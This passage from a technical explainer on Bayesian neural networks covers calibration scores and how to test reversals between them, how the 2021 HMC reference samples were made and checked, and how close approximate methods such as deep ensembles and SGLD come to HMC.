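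Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduce the cost of mean-field inference by writing each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learning independent Gaussians for their entries. One of their tests predicts whether intensive-care patients will die, using the MIMIC-III hospital records:

| MIMIC-III | AUROC | Error detection | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
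| Ordinary network | 0.922 | 0.145 | 0.284 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.929 | 0.237 | 0.300 |
| Full mean-field | 0.895 | 0.412 | 0.401 |
| Low-rank | 0.895 | 0.540 | 0.433 |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Error detection measures how well the model's uncertainty identifies its own mistakes, using the area under a precision–recall curve, and higher is better. The low-rank network ranks first on error detection and last on NLL. Error detection can favor models that make more mistakes, because its baseline is the model's error rate.

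The networks rank patients well, with AUROCs of about 0.9, but their NLLs are poor, probably because they are miscalibrated. In these data, 8.4% of the patients died. If the test patients died at that rate, forecasting 8.4% for everyone would give an NLL of about 0.29, as good as or better than every network in the table except the ordinary one. SWAG shows the same pattern on this task, with an AUROC of 0.922, an NLL of 0.359 and an ECE of 0.190.

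Similar reversals occur in regression, where calibration error compares the share of true values that fall inside a model's prediction intervals with the share that should. In forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, the deep ensemble of Toure and Stephens had the smallest average error (10.45, against 10.55 for full mean-field inference) but the worst calibration error (0.317, against 0.111). Its intervals were too narrow and contained only 31% of the true values, against 79% for the mean-field network. On a small dataset about the energy use of buildings, the deep ensemble of Seligmann and colleagues had a tenth of the squared error of a single network but five times its calibration error, because the ensemble's intervals were too wide.

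### Comparisons in which the scores agree

The scores usually agree when one kind of miscalibration is much larger than the other differences between the methods. iWildCam, another WILDS dataset, contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with test photographs from new locations. The comparison on iWildCam used the same six methods as the CIFAR-10 table, with the Bayesian ones mostly confined to the last layer. All the single models were overconfident, and for every method the ensemble had better accuracy, ECE and NLL than the single model. For example, the deep ensemble had an accuracy of 0.752, an ECE of 0.019 and an NLL of 1.068, compared with 0.708, 0.140 and 1.514 for an ordinary network.

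Seligmann and colleagues scored 15 models on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images artificially corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage. The rank correlation between the models' ECE and NLL is 0.66 on clean images and 0.84 at the strongest corruption. Most of the models are overconfident on badly damaged images, some of them extremely so, and extreme overconfidence worsens both scores. ECE and NLL are therefore most likely to disagree on familiar test data, where the models are accurate and differences in calibration are small.

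### Telling a real reversal from noise

When two scores rank a pair of methods in opposite orders, the difference on either score could be due to chance. Scores vary with the choice of test examples and with random elements of training, such as the starting weights.

To measure the effect of the test examples, one should compare two methods example by example, because they share the same test set and tend to find the same examples hard. For each example i, take the difference between the two losses:

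d_i = −ln p_A(y_i | x_i) + ln p_B(y_i | x_i)

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that methods A and B give to the true class y_i. With N examples, if d̄ is the mean of the differences and s is their standard deviation, an approximate 95% interval for the difference in NLL is

d̄ ± 2s/√N.

If the interval excludes zero, the sign of the difference is unlikely to depend on which examples were in the test set. The same formula works for the Brier score and accuracy.

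The paired interval is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. In an earlier example, two models were both 90% accurate, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.99, and their separate NLL intervals overlapped on 10,000 test points. If the two models make the same mistakes, the difference d_i is 0.347 on each of the 9,000 correct predictions and −3.401 on each of the 1,000 wrong ones. The mean is −0.028 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the paired interval is −0.028 ± 0.022. This interval excludes zero, so the reversal between NLL and the other scores is probably real.

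This interval is less reliable when a few test points dominate the NLL, because another test set might contain no such points or twice as many. Removing each method's ten largest losses shows whether the ranking depends on them.

ECE isn't an average of per-example losses, so the paired formula doesn't apply to it. The formula does apply to signed ECE, which is the mean over examples of the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. Signed ECE can be tested instead for the many models that are miscalibrated in the same direction nearly everywhere. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.007 for single dropout and 0.031 for ensembled dropout. With accuracy above 0.92 and 10,000 test images, two standard errors on either value are about 0.005, so the ensemble really is more underconfident.

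For ordinary ECE, one can resample the test set many times with replacement, keeping its size the same, and recompute the difference between the two methods each time. The range of those differences gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Resampling adds chance error that makes both ECEs too high, so only their difference is useful.

Repeating the training with several random seeds measures the variation from training, but it does not replace the paired test, because all the seeds usually share one test set. Jordahn and colleagues report standard errors of 0.002 or less for most ECEs on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, from 30 seeds. But SST-2 has only 1,821 test sentences, and on a two-class test set of that size, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.015 to 0.02 by chance with 15 equal-width bins. The deep ensemble of 20 networks has an ECE of 0.024 and the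 ensemble of Laplace networks with flows has 0.018, a difference that more seeds would not make meaningful.

Intervals for ensembles can also be too narrow when the ensembles share networks. Jordahn and colleagues drew their ensembles of 20 from the same 30 networks, so any two ensembles have at least 10 networks in common. On Amazon-WILDS and RxRx1, Seligmann and colleagues trained six models and left out a different one for each ensemble of five, so any two ensembles share four models. The largest gaps in their tables would still exceed wider intervals, but differences of a few thousandths might not.

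Any reversal that involves ECE must also hold when the bins change. A reasonable sweep uses equal-width and equal-mass bins, with 10, 15, 30 and 50 of each, and takes only a few seconds. If method A has the lower ECE with some bins and method B with others, there is no consistent ECE ranking for NLL to reverse.

The last check is to report every score before and after temperature scaling of each method's averaged predictions. If a difference in NLL disappears, the methods differed mainly in their overall confidence. If it remains, the cause is refinement or miscalibration that one temperature can't remove. This check requires scaling every method. The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues scales only the ordinary network, so it shows how well a low-compute baseline can do, but not whether the Bayesian methods would be ahead if they were scaled too.

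For reversals that pass these checks, the following table gives the usual interpretation, where A and B are any two methods scored on the same test set:

| A compared with B | Usual interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better ECE, worse accuracy and NLL | A is better calibrated but has worse refinement | Last-layer iVON against a deep ensemble on RxRx1 |
| Better accuracy and NLL, worse ECE | A has better refinement and its overall confidence is off, which temperature scaling can often correct | Ensembled against single dropout on CIFAR-10 |
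| Better accuracy, worse ECE and NLL | A is right more often but too confident when it is wrong | Bayes by Backprop against an ordinary network on Amazon-WILDS |
| Better ECE and Brier score, worse NLL | A makes a small number of errors with extreme confidence | Confidence of 0.99 against 0.70, both 90% accurate |
| Much better accuracy, similar NLL | Confident errors cancel A's better refinement | Ordinary network against last-layer iVON on RxRx1 |
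| Better NLL, but only before temperature scaling | A and B differ mainly in overall confidence | Confidence of 0.90 against 0.99, both 90% accurate |

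## How is an HMC reference made, and can it be trusted?

HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. It simulates the particle's motion for a while, records where it ends up, and repeats. With unlimited time, it would sample the exact posterior. A real run is finite, so its value as a reference depends on its settings and on the checks people can make afterwards.

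### The algorithm

The height of the landscape at weights w is the potential energy

U(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w).

This is the usual training loss, summed over the whole training set, plus the penalty that comes from the prior. The constant p(D) in Bayes' rule plays no role, which is fortunate because nobody can compute it. HMC also gives every weight a momentum. With m as the vector of momenta, the total energy is

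H(w, m) = U(w) + ½‖m‖²

where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared momenta. HMC draws pairs (w, m) with probability density proportional to exp(−H(w, m)). This density is the posterior multiplied by a standard Gaussian for m, so dropping the momenta leaves draws from the posterior. One iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion with many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:
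   m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w).
3. Accept the endpoint (w′, m′) with probability min(1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′))). After a rejection, the chain keeps its old weights and counts them again as the next sample.

The gradient ∇U needs a pass through all the training data, so each leapfrog step takes about as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training. Perfectly simulated motion would keep H constant, and HMC would accept every endpoint. Leapfrog steps make small errors, and the acceptance rule corrects for them exactly. An endpoint with 0.5 more energy than the start, for example, has a 61% chance of acceptance. (The pseudocode in the paper by Izmailov and colleagues has a misprint here. It divides one log density by another, where the rule needs the exponential of their difference.)

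One weight is enough to show how this works. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian, so U(w) = w²/2 up to a constant and the gradient is w. The chain is at w = 1, the new momentum is 0.5, and Δ is 0.5:

| Leapfrog steps | Weight | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.125 | −0.031 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.969 | −0.555 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 0.570 | −0.939 | 0.604 |

The energy stays close to 0.625 throughout and ends slightly lower than it started, so HMC accepts w = 0.570 with probability 1.

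The number of steps matters as much as their size. After a short trajectory the new network is almost a copy of the old one, and after a very long one the extra computation may gain nothing. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a trajectory length (the number of steps times Δ) of

τ = πα/2

where α is the standard deviation of the prior. Their reason comes from the case in which the distribution is itself a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction. The weights then swing back and forth like a pendulum with period 2πα, and πα/2 is a quarter of a swing. After a quarter swing, the new position is exactly α times the starting momentum. Since the momentum was a fresh random draw, the new weights don't depend on the old ones at all. In the example α is 1 and a quarter swing lasts 1.57. The three steps cover 1.5, and the weight ends at 0.57, near the starting momentum of 0.5.

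A neural network's posterior isn't a simple Gaussian, so the formula relies on the prior setting the scale of most weights. Izmailov and colleagues checked this in their own samples and found that most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's. The check is somewhat circular, because the sampler already used the formula. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) provide separate support in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They drew up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains for small networks. When a network had many more units than it needed, the distributions of individual weights in its middle layers closely resembled the prior, but those in the first and last layers often looked quite different.

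### The 2021 run

Izmailov and colleagues computed the best-known HMC reference for a modern architecture. Their CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network. They replaced the usual ReLU with a smooth activation function because HMC accepted more endpoints when the posterior density was smoother. They trained without data augmentation on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, split evenly across 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip computed the gradient on its 80 images, and the chips combined their results at every leapfrog step.

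| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/40 |
| Leapfrog steps per sample | 70,248 | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Chains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Samples discarded per chain | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Samples kept per chain | 240 | 40 | 400 |
| Samples kept in total | 720 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |

The step counts follow from the formula. With a prior variance of 1/5, α is 0.447 and τ is 0.702, which takes 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. (For CIFAR-100, the main text of the paper gives the same 720 samples as for CIFAR-10. The table uses the smaller number from the appendix, which matches the computation reported there.)

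The discarded samples are the burn-in, the early part of a chain that still depends on its random starting point. Including burn-in, the CIFAR-10 run took 70,248 × 290 × 3, or about 61 million, passes through the data (epochs). The ensemble of 50 ordinary networks in the same paper took 25,000 epochs, about 2,400 times fewer. At an hour per sample, each chain took about 12 days.

The small step size accounts for most of this. Izmailov and colleagues tried four sizes on CIFAR-10, with 50 iterations each. They moved to every endpoint regardless of the acceptance rule, but recorded the probability that the rule would have given:

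| Step size | Leapfrog steps per sample | Mean acceptance probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70,248 | 72.2% | 0.331 |
| 0.00005 | about 14,050 | 46.3% | 0.341 |
| 0.0001 | about 7,025 | 22.2% | 0.341 |
| 0.0005 | about 1,405 | 12.5% | 0.895 |

The reference run used the smallest step size. If it also accepted 72% of its endpoints, about 200 of its 720 samples are repeats of the one before. The table also gives slight evidence that the acceptance rule matters little for test scores, since a run with a tenth of the computation had an NLL only 0.01 worse, but that doesn't show that its predictions were the same.

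Longer trajectories improved accuracy and NLL, as expected. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues took the small gain as a sign that barriers between high-probability regions of the posterior don't limit HMC much.

They chose the burn-in by plotting test performance against the number of discarded samples. On IMDB there was no trend, and discarding 10 samples would have been enough. On CIFAR-10 performance rose slowly and levelled off at about 50, the number they then discarded in the main runs on the image and text datasets. The CIFAR-10 samples they kept therefore begin roughly where the visible trend stops, which leaves little margin.

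### What the R-hat check found

A single chain can look stable because it is stuck. The usual remedy is to start several chains from different random points and ask whether they end up with the same distribution. The R-hat statistic, which Gelman and Rubin proposed in 1992, puts a number on this. It applies to any single quantity, such as the probability of "cat" for one test photograph. Suppose there are M chains with N samples each. Let W be the variance of the quantity within a chain, averaged over the chains, and let V be the variance of the M chain means. The version that Izmailov and colleagues used is

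R-hat = ((M + 1)/M) · ((N − 1)/N + V/W) − (N − 1)/(MN).

For long chains, R-hat is close to 1 + ((M + 1)/M) · V/W, so it is about 1 if the chain means agree and grows as they move apart. Textbooks often take the square root, so an R-hat of 1.1 here corresponds to about 1.05 under their definition.

Take three chains of 240 samples in which the probability of "cat" has a standard deviation of 0.2:

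| Mean probability of "cat" in each chain | R-hat |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 1.08 |
| 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 | 2.33 |

A common cut-off is 1.1. With three chains of this length, a quantity passes if the scatter of the chain means is less than about 28% of the spread within a chain. This is a loose standard for a reference, since the chains in the first row pass even though they differ by up to 10 percentage points.

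Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every class probability on every test input. About 91% of the values were below 1.1 for CIFAR-10 and about 98% for IMDB. They also computed R-hat for each weight. Most of these values did not indicate poor mixing, but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. Slices through the posterior density also suggested this, because a plane through three samples from one chain looked different from a plane through one sample from each of three chains.

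Disagreement between chains about the weights may be harmless. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer et al., 2024) explains why a network's posterior contains many copies of the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, and under the usual Gaussian prior both versions have the same posterior density. A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Two chains in different copies will have a huge R-hat for some weights but make identical predictions. A large R-hat for a weight therefore doesn't show whether a chain missed something important or only reached an equivalent copy.

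The difference between the two datasets fits Kobialka and colleagues' finding in small networks that the posterior becomes smoother and less fragmented as the network grows relative to the task. The IMDB network has far more weights than training reviews, and its chains mixed better. The ResNet-20 has fewer weights and more training data, so the data constrain it more tightly.

### Do the chains represent the posterior?

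The main academic objection came in 2023, when Sharma and colleagues argued in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that the chains disagree too much to represent the posterior. The 2021 paper's own figures partly support this. On CIFAR-10, 9% of the class probabilities fail a loose test, and one chain picks a different top class from the other two combined on about 6% of test images. The paper nevertheless reports no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, which is too strong a conclusion from these figures.

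Lucius Bushnaq goes further in a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. HMC generalised worse than networks trained with SGD, which Bushnaq finds implausible because no method should beat correct Bayesian updating. Bushnaq concludes that the sampler must be at fault, and suggests that the chains mix in their predictions but not in their weights. On this account, large basins of the loss landscape hold simple functions that generalise well and should get most of the samples, but the chains may move quickly between basins and spend too much time in small ones.

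HMC had the best accuracy and NLL of all the methods on ordinary test data, but even a single SGD network beat it on images that had been artificially corrupted to a high degree. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee good predictions on corrupted images, because they don't come from the same distribution as the training images.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. The acceptance rule makes the posterior the only distribution that HMC can settle into, so moving freely between basins would let a chain visit each in proportion to its probability over time. The danger is that a chain moves too slowly and stays near where it began. Izmailov and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that one chain jumps between isolated peaks.

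Agreement between HMC chains doesn't prove that they sample each kind of function in proportion to its posterior probability. Three chains that start in the same way could all settle in similar regions and miss another region that holds more probability, and R-hat would still be close to 1.

Izmailov and colleagues concede that they can never be sure a chain has converged, because it may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. They respond that they chose the settings most likely to give convergence (long trajectories and several long chains) and ran the available diagnostics. They also tested HMC on an artificial regression problem with 120 data points generated from a network of the same architecture, and two independent chains gave almost identical predictions. This test again only compares one chain with another, because nobody has the exact answer for such a network.

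Sommer and Rügamer think that diagnostics on weights and on predictions are both poor. Diagnostics on weights are not very informative because of the symmetries, and diagnostics on predictions can make chains look more alike than they are. They list better convergence checks for BNNs as an open problem. Sommer and colleagues (2024) developed a partial solution that splits a single chain into parts and compares them. This shows whether the chain has explored its own surroundings, but doesn't assess other regions.

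The 2021 HMC samples are the most careful estimate of the posterior for a network of that kind, and the disagreement between chains gives a rough estimate of their error. A difference between two approximate methods is not meaningful if it is smaller than this error. The true error could be larger if all three chains share a bias. The paper's regression results are weaker references because each comes from a single chain of 90 iterations, with no other chain to compare it against.

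### Stricter acceptance in smaller runs

Researchers with small networks can hold the HMC reference to higher standards. Many use the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that automatically sets the step size to reach a target acceptance rate and ends each trajectory when it begins to turn back on itself.

| Run | Network | Acceptance rate | Chains | Samples kept per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
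| Izmailov and colleagues (2021) | ResNet-20 | 72%, in a test at the same step size | 3 | 240 |
| Sommer and colleagues (2024) | Fully connected, up to 64 units per layer | Target of 80% | Up to 12 | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| Zhumekenov and colleagues (2026) | Fully connected, 20 parameters | Target of 95% | 1 | 1,000 |

The strictest run in the table is from Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026), who used it in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* to test a faster method that others had proposed. Their network separates points inside a circle from points outside it, using 500 training points. The acceptance rate was near its target, and the sampler reported no divergences, which are trajectories where the simulation breaks down numerically. The 1,000 samples were about as informative as nearly 1,000 independent ones. But they warn against treating the samples as the true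 posterior, since one chain describes only one local peak. They wanted a local reference because the method they were testing is also local.

A high acceptance rate is evidence that the simulated motion is accurate, but not that the chain has covered much of the posterior. A chain can accept 95% of its endpoints without ever leaving one valley. In the table, the run with the lowest acceptance rate has better evidence of coverage than the run with the highest, because it has three chains to compare.

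Samplers can also fail in more obvious ways. Sommer and colleagues (2024) ran HMC and NUTS on small regression datasets and counted how many chains outperformed a linear model. HMC with fixed settings did so in only 1% of experiments. NUTS did much better with tanh units, although its reliability fell as the networks grew. With ReLU and similar units, many chains never left the area around their starting point, and extending the warm-up from 10,000 steps to 100,000 rarely helped. The 2021 run avoided this problem with a tuned prior and very long trajectories, but the output of a default sampler on a small network can't be assumed to be the ground truth.

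Some researchers therefore set rules in advance for discarding reference runs. *Inferring Neural Activity Changes under Recording Uncertainty with Transformers and Variational Inference* (Chapagain and Chapagain, 2026) compares several approximations with reference samples for a model of how often neurons in a mouse's brain fire, and uses a reference only if it passes a set of sampling checks. The model is much simpler than a BNN, but the same rule is easy to apply to BNNs, and it prevents a failed chain from making a good approximation look bad.

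### Samplers without an acceptance step

The acceptance rule becomes harder to satisfy as networks grow. The energy is a sum over all the weights and data, and its squared error grows in proportion to the number of weights. To keep the same acceptance rate, a larger network needs smaller steps, so its chain moves more slowly. Several recent samplers drop the rule, which introduces a small bias.

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, divide the error of any sampling run into parts caused by chains that still depend on where they started, the finite step size, and the limited number of samples. The acceptance rule removes only the step-size error, and they argue that modestly reducing the step size makes that error negligible next to the other two.

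The MILE method first trains several networks in the ordinary way, then starts one chain from each. Within a chain, the weights move at constant speed. The gradient steers them towards higher posterior probability, while random noise continually makes small changes to their direction. During warm-up, the sampler adjusts its step size until the energy error per weight reaches a chosen level. This error replaces the acceptance rate as the measure of accuracy.

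Each MILE chain takes 60,000 steps with two full-data gradients per step, or 120,000 gradients in total. HMC needed more than that for two samples in the 2021 CIFAR-10 run, but MILE's largest test network had only about 106,000 weights. An earlier ensemble method that uses NUTS needs about nine times as many gradients as MILE.

MILE had a better test log-likelihood than the NUTS ensemble on all six regression datasets they shared, for example 0.612 against 0.558 per test point on one and 2.300 against 2.072 on another. This makes MILE clearly attractive for prediction, but the gaps are a problem for using the methods as evidence about the posterior. Both start from trained networks and aim at the same posterior, so their scores would match if both had converged. Unless the gaps are noise (the comparison used three random splits of each dataset), at least one of the methods hasn't converged.

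*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2025) describes another sampler, SMS-UBU, which uses one small batch of data per step. It uses the same energy as HMC but adds friction and random noise to the motion. The sampler goes through all the batches in a random order and then again in reverse, which cancels much of the error from using batches. Halving the step size cuts the remaining bias to about a quarter, compared with half for ordinary stochastic-gradient samplers.

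Their proof of this assumes that the landscape is a single smooth bowl, which is false for neural networks. Paulin and colleagues therefore change the target. They train a network, average its weights over the last few epochs to get a point w*, and sample from

p*(w) ∝ p(w|D) · exp(−‖w − w*‖² / (2ρ²))

inside a box around w*. The extra factor pulls the weights back towards w*. With ρ = 0.14, the value in their experiments, it keeps each weight within a few tenths of its trained value. In Bayesian terms, the factor acts as an additional prior centred on a network that has already seen the data, so the data count twice.

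Four chains started near the same w* agreed well, with R-hat values for the training loss close to 1, which is good evidence that SMS-UBU samples its local target accurately. Paulin and colleagues acknowledge that this target can be far from the full posterior, and they run several chains from separately trained networks to get closer. Their networks also use batch normalisation, which leaves no clean likelihood, so their samples couldn't serve as a reference for the exact model in any case.

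### The case for many short chains

In their 2026 position paper, Sommer and Rügamer defend both of these choices, dropping the acceptance rule and running many chains in parallel. They argue that applying the rule in a large network leads to very low acceptance rates, and that having so few distinct samples does more harm than the bias the rule removes. They also doubt that one long chain can explore a large posterior, because successive samples become more alike as the number of weights grows. Since ordinary training finds good regions quickly, they think it is better to use the same computation to train many networks and start a short chain from each. They attribute the small number of chains in the 2021 study to limited computing power.

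They accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large BNN, and describe sampling as an approximate method like the others. They claim it approximates better because it doesn't force the posterior into a fixed shape such as a Gaussian. This is a good argument for using these samplers to make predictions, but bias matters more in a reference, because any error there counts against the methods people compare with it.

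Kobialka and colleagues added chains one at a time for a fully connected network and a convolutional one, and the test log-likelihood stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. This is some evidence that 10 to 20 chains are enough, because the score would probably keep rising for longer if the posterior had many important regions separated by barriers. But all the chains start in the same way, so the score would also level off if the starting procedure always missed the same region.

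The methods differ in what they would sample with unlimited computation and in what they cover in practice:

| Method | Target | Acceptance rule | Coverage in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 2021 run | Full posterior | Yes | Three chains from random starting points, with partial agreement |
| NUTS, one chain | Full posterior | Yes | One local region |
| MILE | Full posterior, as the step size goes to zero | No | The surroundings of each trained network |
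| SMS-UBU | Posterior restricted to the area around each trained network | No | The same restricted areas |

Starting HMC chains from trained networks introduces an error that smaller steps can't remove. Suppose the posterior has two regions, one with 90% of the probability and one with 10%, and ordinary training ends up in each half the time. If the chains never cross between them, half will sample each region, and an equal average will give the small region five times its proper weight. Chains started at random points have the same problem if they can't cross, but their starting points weren't selected by an optimiser.

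Comparing chains with different step sizes can measure part of the bias in a reference sampler that has no acceptance rule. Paulin and colleagues did this for a simpler model, a multinomial logistic regression on images of clothing. They ran pairs of chains with the same random numbers, one with twice the step size of the other, and compared the predicted probabilities. If halving the step size barely changes the predictions, the missing acceptance rule isn't an important source of error. The test can't detect a region that neither chain visited.

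## How is distance to the HMC reference measured, and how close do methods come?

Izmailov and colleagues measure how close an approximate method comes to their HMC reference by agreement and total variation (TV), which compare the two sets of class probabilities image by image. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the HMC reference gives to class k on image x, and q_k(x) the other method's probability. Over N test images,

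agreement = (1/N) Σ_i [top class of p(x_i) = top class of q(x_i)]

TV = (1/N) Σ_i ½ Σ_k |p_k(x_i) − q_k(x_i)|

The square bracket is 1 if both predictions have the same top class and 0 otherwise. Higher agreement means a closer match, while TV runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that give no probability to the same class.

### Both measures on three images

The table compares two invented methods, C and D, with an invented HMC reference. The probabilities are for cat, dog and fox, in that order.

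| Image | HMC | Method C | TV of C | Method D | TV of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.60, 0.32, 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.47, 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.12, 0.22, 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.04 |

For method C on the first image, the sum is ½(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25. C has the same top class as HMC on all three images, so its agreement is 100%. D ranks dog above cat on the second image, which lowers its agreement to 67%. Yet D's probabilities are much closer to HMC's. Its one disagreement is on an image where HMC gives cat and dog nearly equal probabilities, while C is far too confident on every image.

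Agreement is the more relevant measure for someone who will use only the predicted class, while TV matters to anyone who will use the probabilities. If every outcome of a decision has a loss between 0 and 1, replacing HMC's probabilities with the method's changes the expected loss of any action on an image by at most the TV for that image.

A third comparison uses predictive entropy, −Σ_k q_k ln q_k, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Izmailov and colleagues compare its distribution over test images across methods. In the example, the average entropy is 0.86 for HMC, 0.48 for C and 0.89 for D, so C is clearly overconfident relative to HMC. But entropy does not depend on which class gets which probability, so a method that swapped HMC's cat and dog probabilities on every image would have exactly the same entropies as HMC.

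Regression needs a different measure, because there is no top class and the prediction is a distribution over real numbers. TV has a defect there too. Two narrow distributions that don't overlap have a TV of 1 whether their centres are 1 unit apart or 100. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, avoids this by measuring how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single real-valued output it is easy to compute from S samples of each distribution. Sort both sets, pair them in order, and take

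W₂ = √((1/S) Σ_s (a_s − b_s)²)

where a_s and b_s are the s-th smallest samples. If HMC gives 1, 2, 3 and 6 and another method gives 2, 2, 3 and 5, the differences are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and W₂ is 0.71. For two Gaussians, W₂² is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A method with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.4 where HMC has 1.0 is therefore 0.6 away. W₂ has the units of the predicted quantity, so its values on different datasets aren't comparable unless the outputs are on the same scale.

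### Why researchers compare predictions and not weights

The comparison with HMC uses only the networks' outputs, even though Bayesian inference defines a distribution over weights. One reason is that neural networks have symmetries, so two chains can be far apart in weight space and still make the same predictions.

Another reason is that the usual distance between weight distributions breaks down for some of the methods. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, treat a deep ensemble as a mixture of very narrow Gaussians, one around each trained network, and work out its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. This divergence is one part of the loss that variational inference minimises to get close to the posterior. It contains the following term for every weight:

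½(λσ² − ln σ² − 1 − ln λ)

Here 1/λ is the prior variance and σ is the width of the narrow Gaussians. With λ = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁷, roughly the rounding precision of a 32-bit number, the term is 15.6 per weight, or about 1.6 million for a network with 100,000 weights. The term grows without limit as σ shrinks. Averaging K networks lowers the total by only ln K, which is 3.9 for an ensemble of 50. By this measure the ensemble is barely better than a single network, although its predictions can be much closer to HMC's.

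Seligmann and colleagues point out that a small TV between predictions doesn't allow definite conclusions about the weights. Agreement and TV also compare only the average predictions of the sampled networks. Suppose half the networks are certain that an image shows a cat and the other half are certain that it shows a dog. Their average is the same as that of a set of networks that all assign each class a probability of 0.5, so both measures treat the two sets as identical. The difference matters for judging whether more data would settle the question. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, is 0.69 nats for the first set and 0 for the second.

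### Distances from HMC on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues measured agreement and TV for the CIFAR-10 network from their 2021 HMC run. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined:

| | Agreement | TV |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC with a cyclical schedule | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
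| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network trained with SGD | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The cyclical schedule repeatedly raises and lowers the step size during the run so that the sampler can move to a new region and then collect samples there. Every approximate method is further from HMC than the HMC chains are from one another, but a deep ensemble closes about two-thirds of the gap in total variation (TV) between a single network's distance from HMC and the chain-to-chain distance.

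The value of 0.074 serves as a floor because smaller distances would be hard to interpret, but a method could still get closer to the reference. Suppose the three chains have independent errors with the same variance, s². The difference between one chain and the average of the other two then has variance 1.5s², while the difference between the exact prediction and the average of all three has variance s²/3. The ratio of the standard deviations is about 2.1, so a perfect method would be roughly 0.035 from the three-chain average. Under the same assumption, the reference's error accounts for little of the distances in the table. Subtracting it in quadrature would reduce cyclical SGHMC's distance only from 0.099 to about 0.093. Neither calculation can reveal a bias shared by all three chains.

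SGLD and the deep ensemble are about equally close to the HMC reference. Both have 91.5% agreement with it to one decimal place, and two standard errors on that figure are about half a percentage point with 10,000 test images. Their total variation distances from the reference differ by 0.005, which is small compared with the reference's own error.

In the April 2021 version of their paper, Izmailov and colleagues wrote that deep ensembles came closer to HMC in TV than SGLD and SGHMC did, but their table shows the reverse. The table is the better guide because it fits their other descriptions. In the abstract of the final conference paper, they describe deep ensembles as about as close to HMC as standard SGLD and closer than standard variational inference, and their conference slides place advanced stochastic-gradient samplers closest to HMC.

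The result that drew the most attention was that deep ensembles came closer to HMC than mean-field inference, which had always been classed as Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by two of the same researchers, argues that if a method called non-Bayesian comes closer to the exact prediction than one called Bayesian, its success is not evidence that Bayesian methods work badly. The argument is sound, provided that the reference is good enough to decide which method is closer. Ensembles lead mean-field inference by 2.7 percentage points in agreement and 0.021 in TV, which is convincing for this network, but they have no such lead over the stochastic-gradient samplers.

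### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

Izmailov and colleagues released their HMC samples and helped organise the 2021 Bayesian deep learning (BDL) competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to see who could come closest to HMC. The organisers judged the light track on CIFAR-10 alone. The extended track also included medical images and UCI-Gap, a set of small regression problems with a region of the inputs missing from the training data.

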